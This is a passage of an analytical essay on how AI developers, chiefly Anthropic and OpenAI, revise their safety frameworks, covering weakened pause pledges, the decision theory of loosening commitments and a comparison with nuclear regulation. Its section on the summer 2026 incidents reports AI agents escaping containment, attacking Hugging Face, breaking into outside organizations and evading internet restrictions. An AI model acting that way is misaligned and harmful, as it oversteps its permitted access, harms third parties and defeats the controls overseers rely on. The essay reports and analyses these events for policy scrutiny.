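A panel of experts can also weigh the changes. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, convenes one about twice a year. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven researchers and governance specialists assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The reviewers graded each company from A to F in each area, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged the grades.

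The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds, in some cases by making the pledge depend on competitors. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute advised Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse these changes.

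The same panel still gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+, unchanged from the winter edition, and the best grade for its framework, a B-. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C. The institute credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to third-party audits, so the reviewers probably weighed additions like these against the dropped pause. Readers can't tell how much each counted, because the institute keeps the individual grades confidential.

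Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several panelists share its concerns. Five of the nine companies, including the four that had retreated, answered the institute's survey. Axios printed a reply from only one company, Mistral, which received the lowest score. Mistral objected that the method penalizes developers who publish their models' weights and let customers add their own safety controls, but this objection has no bearing on the finding about pauses.

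The reviewers worked from evidence collected up to June 3, 2026, so their grades don't take account of the incidents that followed that summer.

### Does the policy tighten after bad news?

A sharper form of the test is to wait for evidence that a danger is greater or a safeguard weaker than the developer had assumed, and then check whether the developer tightens its written policy on that subject. This avoids most of the trouble with counting, because only the commitments related to that evidence matter. It also deals with the explanation that early frameworks promised too much, because a framework that is too strict in many places can still be too weak where the new evidence applies.

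The observer has to distinguish written commitments from temporary measures. A pause may do more immediate good than any amendment, but the company decides when to end it, and the framework then requires no more than it did before. A new rule also applies the next time a similar situation arises, when the managers may be different and the competition fiercer.

An honest company can also fail this test. Its framework may already have prohibited what went wrong, in which case the company needs to follow the existing rule rather than write a new one. Or the company may need time to work out what the new rule should be. Anthropic took a year over version 3.0 of its framework, so a few weeks without an amendment are very weak evidence of bad faith.

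Anthropic did once respond to bad news by promising more. Around the launch of Claude Opus 4.5, it was struggling to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and its assessments had become more subjective than it liked. It therefore promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It kept that promise for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold at which its policy required such an analysis. The promise was not part of the policy, but version 3.0 of the policy, published two weeks later, required regular Risk Reports.

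### Anthropic's four revisions of spring and summer 2026

Zhu's main count leaves out every change Anthropic made after version 3.0. The company revised its policy four more times by July 2026 and gave its reasons in the changelog of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, April 2 | Redefines the AI research threshold; changes how the company uses staff feedback on Risk Reports; confirms that it may pause when the policy doesn't require it | Four commitments weaker, one new, in Zhu's separate trace |
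| 3.2, April 29 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers; requires regular briefings for the Trust | Tighter |
| 3.3, May 26 | Revises the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons; changes when the company must report on a single model between Risk Reports | Not stated |
| 3.4, July 8 | Narrows the AI research threshold; changes who sees Risk Reports and what they cover; requires disclosure of redactions | Mostly looser |

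The AI research threshold shows how a clarification can also loosen a commitment. One way to cross the threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress, which Anthropic defines as two years' progress in one. In the company's example, computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would mean a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year.

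In version 3.4, Anthropic addressed the case where AI only makes up for a slowdown. If progress without AI tools would have fallen to threefold a year and the tools keep it at ninefold, they have doubled the rate, because two years of threefold progress make ninefold. But progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't cross the threshold, because the trend might well continue without speeding up. That reason is sensible if the threshold is meant to detect runaway improvement, but the decision still makes the threshold harder to reach.

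Two other changes in version 3.4 reduced the company's reporting obligations. Unredacted Risk Reports now have to go to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance received them. Anthropic said some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The reports may also describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication, which Anthropic expects will help its staff write more thorough reports. But version 3.4 also added a requirement that Anthropic disclose each redaction in the public version, which it says its previous report already did.

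### The incidents of summer 2026

Version 3.4 took effect three days before the first of the summer's best-known incidents, an attack between July 11 and 13 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. On July 30, as Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during misconfigured tests, some of them as early as April.

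Containment, the safeguard meant to keep a model under test away from real systems, failed at both companies. The bad-news test is therefore whether either company has since written down a stronger containment commitment.

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. It also promised to revise its safety rules, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The latest Preparedness Framework in Zhu's corpus, compiled in September 2026, is version 2, from April 2025. The corpus also includes a separate OpenAI governance framework from May 2026, but that predates the attack. Because the corpus was compiled within weeks of the promise, it can't show that OpenAI broke it, but it does show that the company's first response was a set of temporary measures, with the written framework unchanged.

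OpenAI paused more of its work in September, after another agent got past restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that condition, which doesn't require it to keep the safeguards later. To pass the test, OpenAI would have to specify in its rewritten rules how it must isolate an agent before a risky exercise and what it must do if the isolation fails.

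Anthropic also relied on temporary measures at first. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its *Risk Report* (2026), also from August, lists the policy changes since the previous report. They cover the two revised thresholds and the rules for the reports, and none concerns containment.

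The Risk Report has a section on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) during training and evaluations. Under version 3.4, once a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep its practice in line with the description or report any noteworthy change. If the section described a stronger sandbox, that would be a written commitment of sorts, but a weaker one than a rule in the policy, because Anthropic could relax the sandbox first and report the change months later.

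Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the company doesn't regard as hard commitments, needs similar care. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its weapons safeguards, almost three months early, and took the goal off the list. The system may well make Anthropic's models safer in practice, but the policy becomes tighter only if the company also promises to maintain what it built.

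### A threshold met and a release paused

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended prospectus, filed on November 10, in which Anthropic said it had met the AI research threshold, one of its own warning lines. The company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Four months earlier, it had made that threshold harder to reach. There is now less reason to suspect that it did so to avoid ever declaring the threshold met.

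However, the declaration may have had little effect so far. Version 3.4 requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed it, though it called that assessment uncertain. If no existing model has crossed the threshold, the requirement doesn't yet apply.

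Anthropic took a stronger step on November 30. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. In July, the Future of Life Institute had complained that AI companies called for a slowdown only on the condition that their rivals stopped too, and that none committed to move first. OpenAI and Anthropic have since each paused some of their work without waiting for their rivals to agree to stop, so in this respect they have done more than they promised.

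Anthropic's pause by itself doesn't tighten its policy, because version 3.4 already let the company pause and resume whenever it saw fit. The company would pass the bad-news test if it wrote into the policy what had made the pause necessary and promised to pause again in the same circumstances.

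## Should loosening need stronger proof than tightening?

Under the last of the five tests, a developer should require stronger grounds for loosening a commitment than for tightening one, even if it takes good and bad news equally seriously. In the weapons example, one worrying trial might be enough to lower the threshold from 10 percent to 5, but the developer might want several reassuring trials before raising it to 30.

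### The case for an unequal burden

The argument for requiring stronger proof to loosen a commitment compares two mistakes a developer can make. If it keeps a safeguard that nobody needs, it wastes money and staff time, and the public waits longer for a useful model. If it drops a safeguard that people need, the result could be a catastrophe of the kind that safety frameworks exist to prevent. The harm from dropping a needed safeguard is also harder to reverse. For example, a company can't retrieve model weights once a thief has copied them.

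The developer gets much of the benefit from loosening its commitments, through an earlier launch or lower security spending, while most victims of an attack would be people with no stake in the company. Even an honest manager can therefore underrate the danger.

People have also relied on the promise, for example when choosing where to work or deciding whether a danger needed a law. They lose something when the company withdraws the promise, even if the safeguard was useless. Reliance is the only reason here to treat an existing promise differently from one the company never made.

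### When to loosen a rule

A short calculation from decision theory turns the first of these considerations into a rule. Let p be the probability that people need the safeguard, in the sense that dropping it would lead to serious harm. Let H be the cost of that harm, and K the cost of keeping the safeguard when nobody needs it. The expected losses are:

- from keeping the safeguard: (1 − p) × K
- from loosening it: p × H

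Loosening is better when pH is smaller than (1 − p)K. Collecting the terms in p gives p(K + H) < K, so the developer should loosen only when

p < K / (K + H)

Suppose the harm from dropping a needed rule would be 19 times as large as the loss from keeping an unneeded one, so H = 19K. The limit is then K/20K, or 5 percent, and the developer has to be more than 95 percent sure that the rule is unneeded before loosening it. If the probability p that the rule is needed is 3 percent, the expected loss is 0.57K from loosening and 0.97K from keeping the rule, so the developer should drop it. If p is 10 percent, the expected losses are 1.9K and 0.9K, so the developer should keep the rule despite being 90 percent sure that it is useless.

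The same limit applies to a new safeguard with the same costs, which the developer should adopt once p rises above 5 percent. The developer should therefore add a safeguard, or keep an existing one, even when there is a 94 percent chance that it isn't needed.

Self-interest can move the limit a long way. If a company bears all of K but expects to bear only a tenth of H, through lawsuits and lost customers, the harm costs it 1.9K instead of 19K. It would then loosen at any probability below 34 percent (1/2.9), even if it were honest about p. This is a reason for someone outside the company to judge the trade-off, or at least to see the figures.

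The limit is lower when people have relied on the promise. Suppose withdrawing the promise causes them a loss of R, whether or not the safeguard turns out to matter. The limit becomes (K − R)/(K + H), so if R is half of K, it falls from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. Advance notice reduces R because people can adjust their plans, so a company that gives notice can justify loosening on somewhat weaker evidence.

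### When people dispute the costs

Nobody can measure H or K precisely, but only the ratio between them affects the basic limit.

| Harm compared with the cost of an unneeded safeguard (H/K) | Loosen only if the chance of needing it is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

A company and its critics might agree, after a good trial, that there is an 8 percent chance a safeguard is necessary. The company drops it because it thinks losing a necessary safeguard would be 4 times as harmful as keeping an unnecessary one, but the critics object because they think it would be 19 times as harmful. Since they already agree on the evidence, another trial would settle the argument only if it moved the probability below 5 percent or above 20. If a developer published its estimates of the probability and both harms, readers could at least see which one they disputed.

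Critics and companies can both exaggerate their estimates. A critic who counts human extinction as an infinite loss gets a limit of zero, so no evidence could justify relaxing any rule that might prevent it. A company can inflate K by counting every benefit of a faster launch, including cures that its model might help to find. Some of K may be harm to safety, since a useless safeguard can occupy security staff who could be working on a useful one. Counting that harm brings the two losses closer together and makes loosening easier to justify.

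### Openness to evidence in both directions

A developer can require stronger proof for loosening than for tightening and still meet the demand that it tighten as readily as it loosens, though the two may look inconsistent. It has to work out what the evidence shows before it decides what to do, and it can treat good and bad news alike in that first step. The consequences of a mistake matter only when it decides. A juror in a criminal trial similarly listens to both sides with equal care and may still acquit a defendant who is probably guilty.

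Suppose the developer will loosen a safeguard only if the estimated chance that the safeguard is needed is below 5 percent. Its estimate starts at 20 percent, and a trial lowers it to 10 percent. The developer should accept the new estimate and keep the safeguard. If a second trial lowers the estimate to 4 percent, the developer should loosen the safeguard. It should be just as willing to run trials that might raise the estimate. If it runs only trials that are likely to lower the estimate, a high standard of proof gives little protection, because the developer will eventually collect enough favorable results to meet that standard.

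Zhu's count of weakened commitments can't show which standard a developer applied, because it doesn't record how strong the evidence was in each case.

### The ratchet objection

If safeguards are easy to add and hard to remove, a framework may only ever get stricter, which gives companies another reason to promise less from the start. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it will need a strict limit on staff access to model weights. Under the 5 percent rule, it should adopt the limit now. But if removing the limit later would take years of argument, its lawyers may advise it to promise only to "consider" one, and the public would lose a safeguard the company would otherwise have offered.

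Companies could reduce this problem by marking some commitments as provisional and setting a date to review them. People would then rely on those commitments less, so R would be smaller and dropping them would do less harm to people's plans.

Requiring stronger proof for loosening can also preserve rules that don't work. In March 2025, in version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to define tests for the next level of danger in advance. It argued in the changelog that dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels" and promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. If Anthropic was right, keeping the old rule would have taken staff time and protected hardly anyone.

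The formula handles such cases easily, because a safeguard that can't work prevents no harm and p is close to zero. Procedures cause trouble when they impose the same long delay on every loosening, including those that don't need it because the evidence already meets a high standard of proof.

A harder objection to answer is that a heavy burden of proof for loosening makes a company more reluctant to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic later gave this problem as a reason for rewriting its policy. If the company avoided the declaration, outsiders would see an unchanged framework and might conclude that the burden of proof was working. So if a developer accepts this burden, somebody independent needs to check its threshold decisions as well as its amendments.

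### How American nuclear plants change their commitments

For more than thirty years, nuclear plants in the United States have faced a heavier burden when they loosen their quality-assurance programs than when they make other changes to them. These programs set out how a plant's operator makes sure that safety equipment and the work done on it meet the required standards. Under section 50.54(a) of the federal nuclear regulations (eCFR), the operator may make a change without prior approval if it does not "reduce the commitments" that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has accepted, but must report it afterward. If the change does reduce them, the operator needs the NRC's approval first. It must identify the change, give the reason, and explain why the revised program would still satisfy the NRC's basic criteria for quality assurance.

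The regulations make a similar distinction for plans that deal with attackers and with radiological emergencies:

| Document | A change that doesn't weaken it | A change that weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality-assurance program | The operator makes it and reports it | Needs NRC approval, which takes effect by default after 60 days |
| Security plans | The operator makes it and reports it within two months | Needs an amendment to the plant's license |
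| Emergency plan | The operator analyzes it, makes it and reports it within 30 days | Needs an amendment to the plant's license |

The 60-day default partly answers the ratchet objection, because a slow regulator can't delay a sensible proposal indefinitely. Newer rules for commercial reactors, in eCFR's *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information*, keep the same arrangement for all three documents.

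The industry has pushed back against the burden. In June 1995 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), a trade association, petitioned the NRC to let plants make a broader range of quality-assurance changes without approval (NRC 1999). NEI said it wanted to make the process more effective and efficient. The NRC responded by listing six kinds of change that would no longer count as reductions. For example, operators may replace specific job titles with generic ones or adopt a newer standard that the NRC has already approved. They may also reorganize their staff, provided that the people responsible for quality keep "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". The amendment drew no significant objections and took effect in April 1999. It made harmless changes easier but kept the burden for all other changes.

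Another NRC rule puts the burden of proof on the regulator. A backfit is a change that the NRC imposes on a plant after approving its design or licensing it. Under section 50.109 (eCFR, *Backfitting*), the NRC generally has to show that the change would bring a "substantial increase" in overall protection and that this justifies the cost. It doesn't have to show this when it enforces an existing rule or a plant's written commitments, or when the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public. It must order any change that is necessary for adequate protection. The rule's current form dates from 1988, after the Union of Concerned Scientists had challenged an earlier version in court (NRC, 1998).

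Under these rules, once a plant is adequately safe, whoever wants to change the accepted arrangement has to justify the change, whether that is the operator wanting to do less or the NRC wanting to demand more. The operator has spent money relying on its license, just as the public has relied on the operator's commitments. An AI developer that tightens its own framework imposes the burden on itself, so it doesn't need the protection an operator gets against new NRC demands. It would have a better claim to that protection if a government ordered it to adopt new safeguards.

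AI frameworks mostly lack two features of the nuclear model: a regulator that can refuse a reduction in commitments, and a minimum standard that the operator didn't write. A nuclear plant can't avoid the burden of proof by starting with a weak quality-assurance program, because the NRC wouldn't accept it, but an AI developer can usually start with a vague promise. A developer could still voluntarily adopt part of the model by requiring outside review before it weakens a commitment and letting other changes take effect at once.

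### Changes made just before a rule applies

The timing of a change can affect how much justification it needs. In May 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticized Anthropic for weakening a security standard about a week before applying it for the first time. One participant in the discussion that followed defended late changes in principle, arguing that people often understand a risk better as the critical moment approaches, so an unbiased company could sometimes conclude at the last minute that a lower standard was enough. The participant conceded that a biased company would also lower its standards at the last minute, and said this was a major reason to prefer something other than voluntary policies.

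Another participant replied that companies publish safety policies partly so that other people can comment in advance and press for better ones, and that a last-minute change leaves no time for this. The participant proposed a presumption against substantially weakening a policy just as the policy is about to apply. A reasonable company might sometimes override the presumption, the participant said, but people should judge a late weakening more harshly if the company hasn't explained it well. A further comment suggested that policies should include a period for public comment before any change takes effect, and that even a short one would help.

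Late timing is weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 percent of self-serving loosenings come in the last month before a rule applies, and that half of honest ones do too, because staff study a rule most closely when they are about to use it. An observer who began with even odds that a loosening was self-serving would raise that chance to only 64 percent (0.9/1.4) on learning that it came late. The better argument for the norm is that outsiders lose the chance to find a mistake, whether or not the company is honest.

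A notice period of a few weeks also usually adds only a small part of K, the loss from keeping an unnecessary rule for as long as it would otherwise have lasted. Regulators accept such delays when they loosen their own rules. Power Magazine reported that on July 1, 2026, the NRC proposed 17 measures, many of which would give reactor operators more flexibility. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* allows 45 days for public comment.

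If a company can't wait that long, it could keep the old rule for the model it is about to release and apply the looser one to later models. Both approaches would need an exception for a rule that turned out to be dangerous in itself.

### Anthropic's narrower security standard of May 2025

The change Greenblatt criticized was to the ASL-3 Security Standard, which governs how well Anthropic must protect the weights of its more dangerous models. The standard lists the groups Anthropic must guard against, including organized criminals, corporate spies and its own employees. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic rewrote a footnote that limits the promise about employees.

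| | Version 2.1, March 31, 2025 | Version 2.2, May 14, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Insider risk that Anthropic promises to control | "Most" | "Basic" |
| Insiders outside the standard | Highly sophisticated insiders whom a state has compromised | All sophisticated insiders, and all insiders whom a state has compromised |
| Meaning of "sophisticated" | Not defined | Has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access |

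The new wording about states probably made little difference, because Anthropic had already excluded state programs that target the company by compromising insiders in the main text of version 2.1. The larger change affected ordinary employees, because Anthropic defined sophistication by access instead of skill. The standard no longer covered theft by an unskilled employee who was allowed to request access to the weights, though it still covered theft by an expert hacker in the sales department who had no such access.

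Eight days later, on May 22, Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025) that it had put the standard into effect for the first time, alongside the release of Claude Opus 4.

On its policy page, Anthropic calls the amendment "a minor revision". Greenblatt thought it might be a large one. Anthropic hadn't said how many employees could get access or what counted as a system that processes weights. If the phrase covered everyone who could work with the weights outside a tightly restricted interface, the standard might exclude much of the technical staff.

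Anthropic's earlier plans give this worry some support. In October 2024 it published a non-binding description of its future ASL-3 safeguards. Employees would lose persistent, high-privilege access to the weights and instead receive temporary access with a colleague's approval. The May definition counts everyone eligible to request that access as sophisticated. But the same plans included an insider threat program and simulated insider attacks, so Anthropic may still have guarded against these employees after it stopped promising to.

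Greenblatt also doubted whether Anthropic could keep out organized criminals, which it still had to do. Criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't withstand a dishonest engineer may not withstand criminals with an engineer's password. He added that employees can judge security by asking themselves how they would steal the weights. They would find it harder to notice and report a failure if the standard no longer aimed to stop employees.

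Anthropic explained the change in its changelog. It said the dangers at this level didn't warrant protection against either group of insiders, because its weapons scenarios involve large numbers of users with unguarded access. Anthropic also required ASL-3 security for models that could automate an entry-level researcher's work. By Greenblatt's account, it argued that theft wasn't central to the risks from those models.

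Greenblatt had some sympathy with the argument about weapons, but replied that someone might steal a model for its commercial value, and copies could then spread widely. He found the argument about AI research much weaker because a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own work. He also noted that the standard had to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, which for AI research meant a "dramatic acceleration" of progress.

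Much of this disagreement is about H. Greenblatt didn't think somewhat weaker security for Opus 4 was a great danger in itself. But the footnote also applied to later, more capable models, whose theft could do more harm. Anthropic could have defended a temporary exception for Opus 4 more easily than a permanent change to the standard. K might also have been large. Another participant in the discussion said very strict security could mean cutting the office off from the internet and having a randomly chosen colleague inspect every command that touched the weights.

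The explanation rests on reasoning about how people would misuse these models, and Anthropic could presumably have done that reasoning when it wrote the standard in October 2024. The explanation also doesn't account for the timing, as the participant who proposed the norm complained.

Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic's safeguards had failed to meet the old wording, because the company would otherwise have had little reason to change it. If so, Anthropic might have been violating its policy before May 14. He also listed innocent explanations. Temporary measures might have met the old standard but cost too much to maintain, or a late assessment might have found a weakness that Anthropic mitigated until it changed the policy. The policy already allowed interim measures, so Anthropic could have dealt with a short delay without lowering the standard.

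Under the nuclear quality assurance rules, an operator would have had to submit this change by March 15 to be sure of an answer before it took effect on May 14. Because the change weakened security, it is closer to a change in a plant's security plan, which would have required a license amendment.

When Anthropic introduced version 3.0 in 2026, it counted the ASL-3 standard as a success because the standard had proved feasible to implement. That is true of the standard as it stood after May 14, but it doesn't show whether the company could have met the earlier version.

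Anyone can check that eight days separated the amendment from the announcement, and that gap conflicts with the norm proposed afterwards. But outsiders can't tell from the dates why Anthropic made the change. It would help to know when staff first proposed the new footnote, when the company decided to apply ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4, and whether its security met the old wording on May 13. Anthropic could publish at least the first two dates without helping anyone steal its models.

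## Would Anthropic's revision of February 2026 pass the tests?

Anthropic rewrote its entire RSP nine months after narrowing the policy's security standard. Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, the day the company announced it. Anthropic explained the revision at length, and both critics and supporters replied in detail, so outsiders have more evidence for judging it than they have for most revisions.

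### What version 3.0 contains

In earlier versions, Anthropic listed capability thresholds and the safeguards it would have in place at each one. In version 3.0, Anthropic splits the safeguards into two lists. The first covers what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and the second covers what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the second list on its own.

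The threshold for sabotage shows how the two lists differ. A model crosses this threshold if people rely on it so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely, for instance by tampering with its successors' training. The industry list calls for a strong argument that the model won't do this. On its own list, Anthropic promises only to describe the model's abilities, its monitoring and the level of risk, though it expects to meet the industry standard as well.

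| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause training of comparable models; withdraw a model or delete its weights if temporary measures fail | No general duty to pause; delays only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Kept, with a promise of equal or stronger measures |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Required at higher thresholds, but never clearly defined | A recommendation for the whole industry |
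| AI research | Two thresholds; the lower one requires an "affirmative case" that Anthropic has reduced the risks enough | One threshold, close to the old higher one; no affirmative case |
| Overall risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |

A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk. It has to state the overall level of risk and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic relies on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous, it must also describe those competitors' safeguards and its efforts to win regulation.

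Outside review of a report is required only if two conditions are both met. First, the report covers a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year. Second, the public version omits so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge Anthropic's conclusions. If Anthropic publishes the report nearly in full, no review is required, however capable the model is.

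The Frontier Safety Roadmap replaces some of the old requirements with public goals. One is to find unconventional ways of protecting the company from the world's best-resourced attackers. Another is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behavior by people or models. Anthropic may change these goals, but says it will try not to lower a goal simply because the company missed it.

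An appendix adds three promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it can match their safety. And if a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

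The two promises to delay don't cover an ordinary close race. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are within a few months of each other, and one of the competitors is careless. Anthropic has no clear lead, and not every competitor is safe, so neither promise applies. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, regards the appendix as a signal of Anthropic's intentions, with modest benefits and drawbacks.

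### How new were the reasons?

Anthropic and Karnofsky gave six main reasons between them.

| Reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|
| Tests don't show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold | Partly a new fact |
| Governments have been slow to act | Long known, by Karnofsky's account |
| Competitors may not adopt the same safeguards | Long known |
| One company can't achieve the highest security alone | Largely long known |
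| The threat of a pause puts pressure on risk assessments | Design flaw found through use |
| Goals that are out of reach don't motivate staff | Design flaw found through use |

Anthropic says its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests don't show that the risk is high. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

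This finding undermines one of the hopes behind the original policy, that a model crossing a threshold would help Anthropic persuade other companies and governments to act. It doesn't show that the risks are lower than Anthropic had thought. When the company couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it put the safeguards in place as a precaution. That response seems right, and it doesn't support a looser rule.

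Anthropic's main argument is that a careful developer that pauses alone lets careless competitors set the pace and loses its ability to do safety research. But Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company was acting on a forecast, and the escape clauses in earlier versions already covered the situation it forecast. Karnofsky says the poor political prospects for regulation weren't a recent discovery and didn't prompt the revision.

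The evidence about security doesn't quite match the clause that changed. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organization, calls its Security Level 5 "currently not possible", but according to GovAI, the standard that Anthropic turned into a recommendation was Level 4. Karnofsky makes a broader argument. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to keep out state-backed attackers by then without something like a pause, possibly for years. But he also recalls thinking, when he first promoted these policies, that such security couldn't be achieved if powerful AI came very soon.

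The two design flaws are more plausibly things Anthropic learned. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities, because the opposite conclusion would have required a pause that could badly damage the company. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgments. He also says that making models resist jailbreaks under ASL-3 was a hard but achievable goal, and many departments cooperated to meet it. The safeguards for the next level looked so daunting that staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or improve security bit by bit and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

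People could hardly have known this without working under the policy, so it passes the check for newness. It also bears directly on the move to nearer goals in the Roadmap. But outsiders have only Karnofsky's word for it.

Anthropic's argument about the pause itself doesn't depend on anything recent. If stopping alone is a mistake in 2026, promising to do so was probably a mistake in 2023. Karnofsky more or less accepts this. He thinks commitments to pause unilaterally were never a good idea. He says he came to support ambitious commitments because he assumed that companies would object to goals they couldn't reach, and because he didn't expect people to treat the policies as rigid promises that would be hard to revise.

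That is a fair account of an honest mistake, and an honest mistake is a legitimate reason to change a rule even without new evidence. But it is Karnofsky's account of his own reasoning, and as Zvi points out, he didn't work at Anthropic when the company made the commitments. Anthropic's leaders haven't explained in the same detail why they promised what they did.

### A long explanation and an incomplete list

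Anthropic disclosed the main change. In its announcement, the company said it was dropping requirements it might be unable to meet alone and adopting ones it thought it could meet. Zhu classifies the end of the training pause as an announced change.

Many smaller changes are harder to find. Zhu identified 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0. Anthropic fully announced 28, partially announced 31 and didn't mention 27. The strict reading counts partially announced changes as silent, which gives 58 silent changes, while the lenient reading gives 27. The policy's changelog has several paragraphs on version 2.0 but two sentences on version 3.0, which describe it as a comprehensive rewrite and refer readers to the announcement. Anthropic also didn't publish a redline for version 3.0, although it published one for the previous revision and for each one since.

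Judging by the figures, Anthropic also told readers more about what it had added than about what it had loosened. It fully announced 14 of the 26 new commitments but only 13 of the 56 that it weakened, removed or moved elsewhere.

Zhu gives some examples. Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and never mentioned doing so. It moved its plans for security audits, which had included testing by well-known outside experts, into its separate compliance framework without telling readers where the plans had gone. It announced the new schedule for Risk Reports but didn't say that it had abolished the rule requiring a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute.

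GovAI also found that Version 3.0 doesn't explain why Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy, along with its references to cyber operations, which it had previously kept under assessment. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If that was the reason, the company could have stated it in a sentence, and people could have argued about it.

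Zhu's figure of more than 14,000 words for Anthropic's account needs some caution, because the announcement is only about 2,000 words long and it isn't clear what else Zhu counted. Whatever the total, neither the announcement nor the changelog includes the missing items. Anthropic passes the disclosure test on its reasons for the central change but fails it on the rest of the revision.

### Who saw the draft?

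Many of Anthropic's staff had advance notice of the revision. Drake Thomas, an employee quoted by Zvi, says that early discussion of such a policy was widely accessible inside the company from January 2025. More people could see drafts close to the final text for at least three months before its release. Zvi also says he has confirmation that the board approved the changes only "very recently".

This was more than a formality. Thomas writes that he felt something like grief for the spirit of the first policy while reading the drafts, although he thought the new policy was better. He also had three significant complaints about the new policy, which he didn't list. Employees' objections may well improve a draft, but the employees still work for the company whose promises are in question.

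A few outsiders also saw the policy early, but what they contributed is much less clear. Time reported that Chris Painter of METR had reviewed an early draft with Anthropic's permission. Karnofsky says many of the questions he got in private feedback were about how different audiences would take the announcement. He doesn't say whether anyone thought Anthropic should go ahead. Anthropic published no independent opinion before it adopted the policy, so the revision fails the outside-review test, at least judging by what is public.

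### What Anthropic tightened

Zhu traced 69 commitments from version 2.2. Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 of them, strengthened four and left nine materially unchanged. Even if all 26 additions count as tightening, the 56 loosened commitments make up 65 percent of the changes.

GovAI makes the best case for a kinder reading of these numbers. Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in operation. It gave up promises about future models, some of which had never had much content because Anthropic had not defined the higher standards. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic tells the public about dangerous models that it uses only internally. It also promises in Version 3.0 to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against a wider set of uses once models can help expert teams make new kinds of biological or chemical weapons.

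But most of the new commitments require Anthropic to describe risks, where the old ones required it to prevent them. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, writing for themselves and not for the organization, doubt that admitting to unacceptable risk in a report would cause as much alarm as a pause. Painter, whom Zvi quotes, had a similar worry. He liked the emphasis on transparent reporting but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off the alarm.

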